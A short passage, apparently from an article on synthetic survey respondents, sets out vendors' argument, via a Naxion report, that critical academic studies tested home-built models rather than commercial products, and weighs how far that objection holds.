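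The main selling points of synthetic respondents are speed and low cost. Vendors' best defense against the critical studies is that most of them did not test a commercial product. *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents*, by the research consultancy Naxion, makes this argument. Academics usually build their own synthetic respondents with a general-purpose model, and Naxion considers many of these tests "almost preordained to produce evidence of inadequacy".

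The objection is fair to the extent that vendors have better data or methods. More personal data alone may not help much, given how little 500 earlier answers improved the Columbia twins. Naxion also says better tests are lacking because vendors rarely let outsiders evaluate their products. It does not assume that the most advanced products are much more accurate than the published research suggests.
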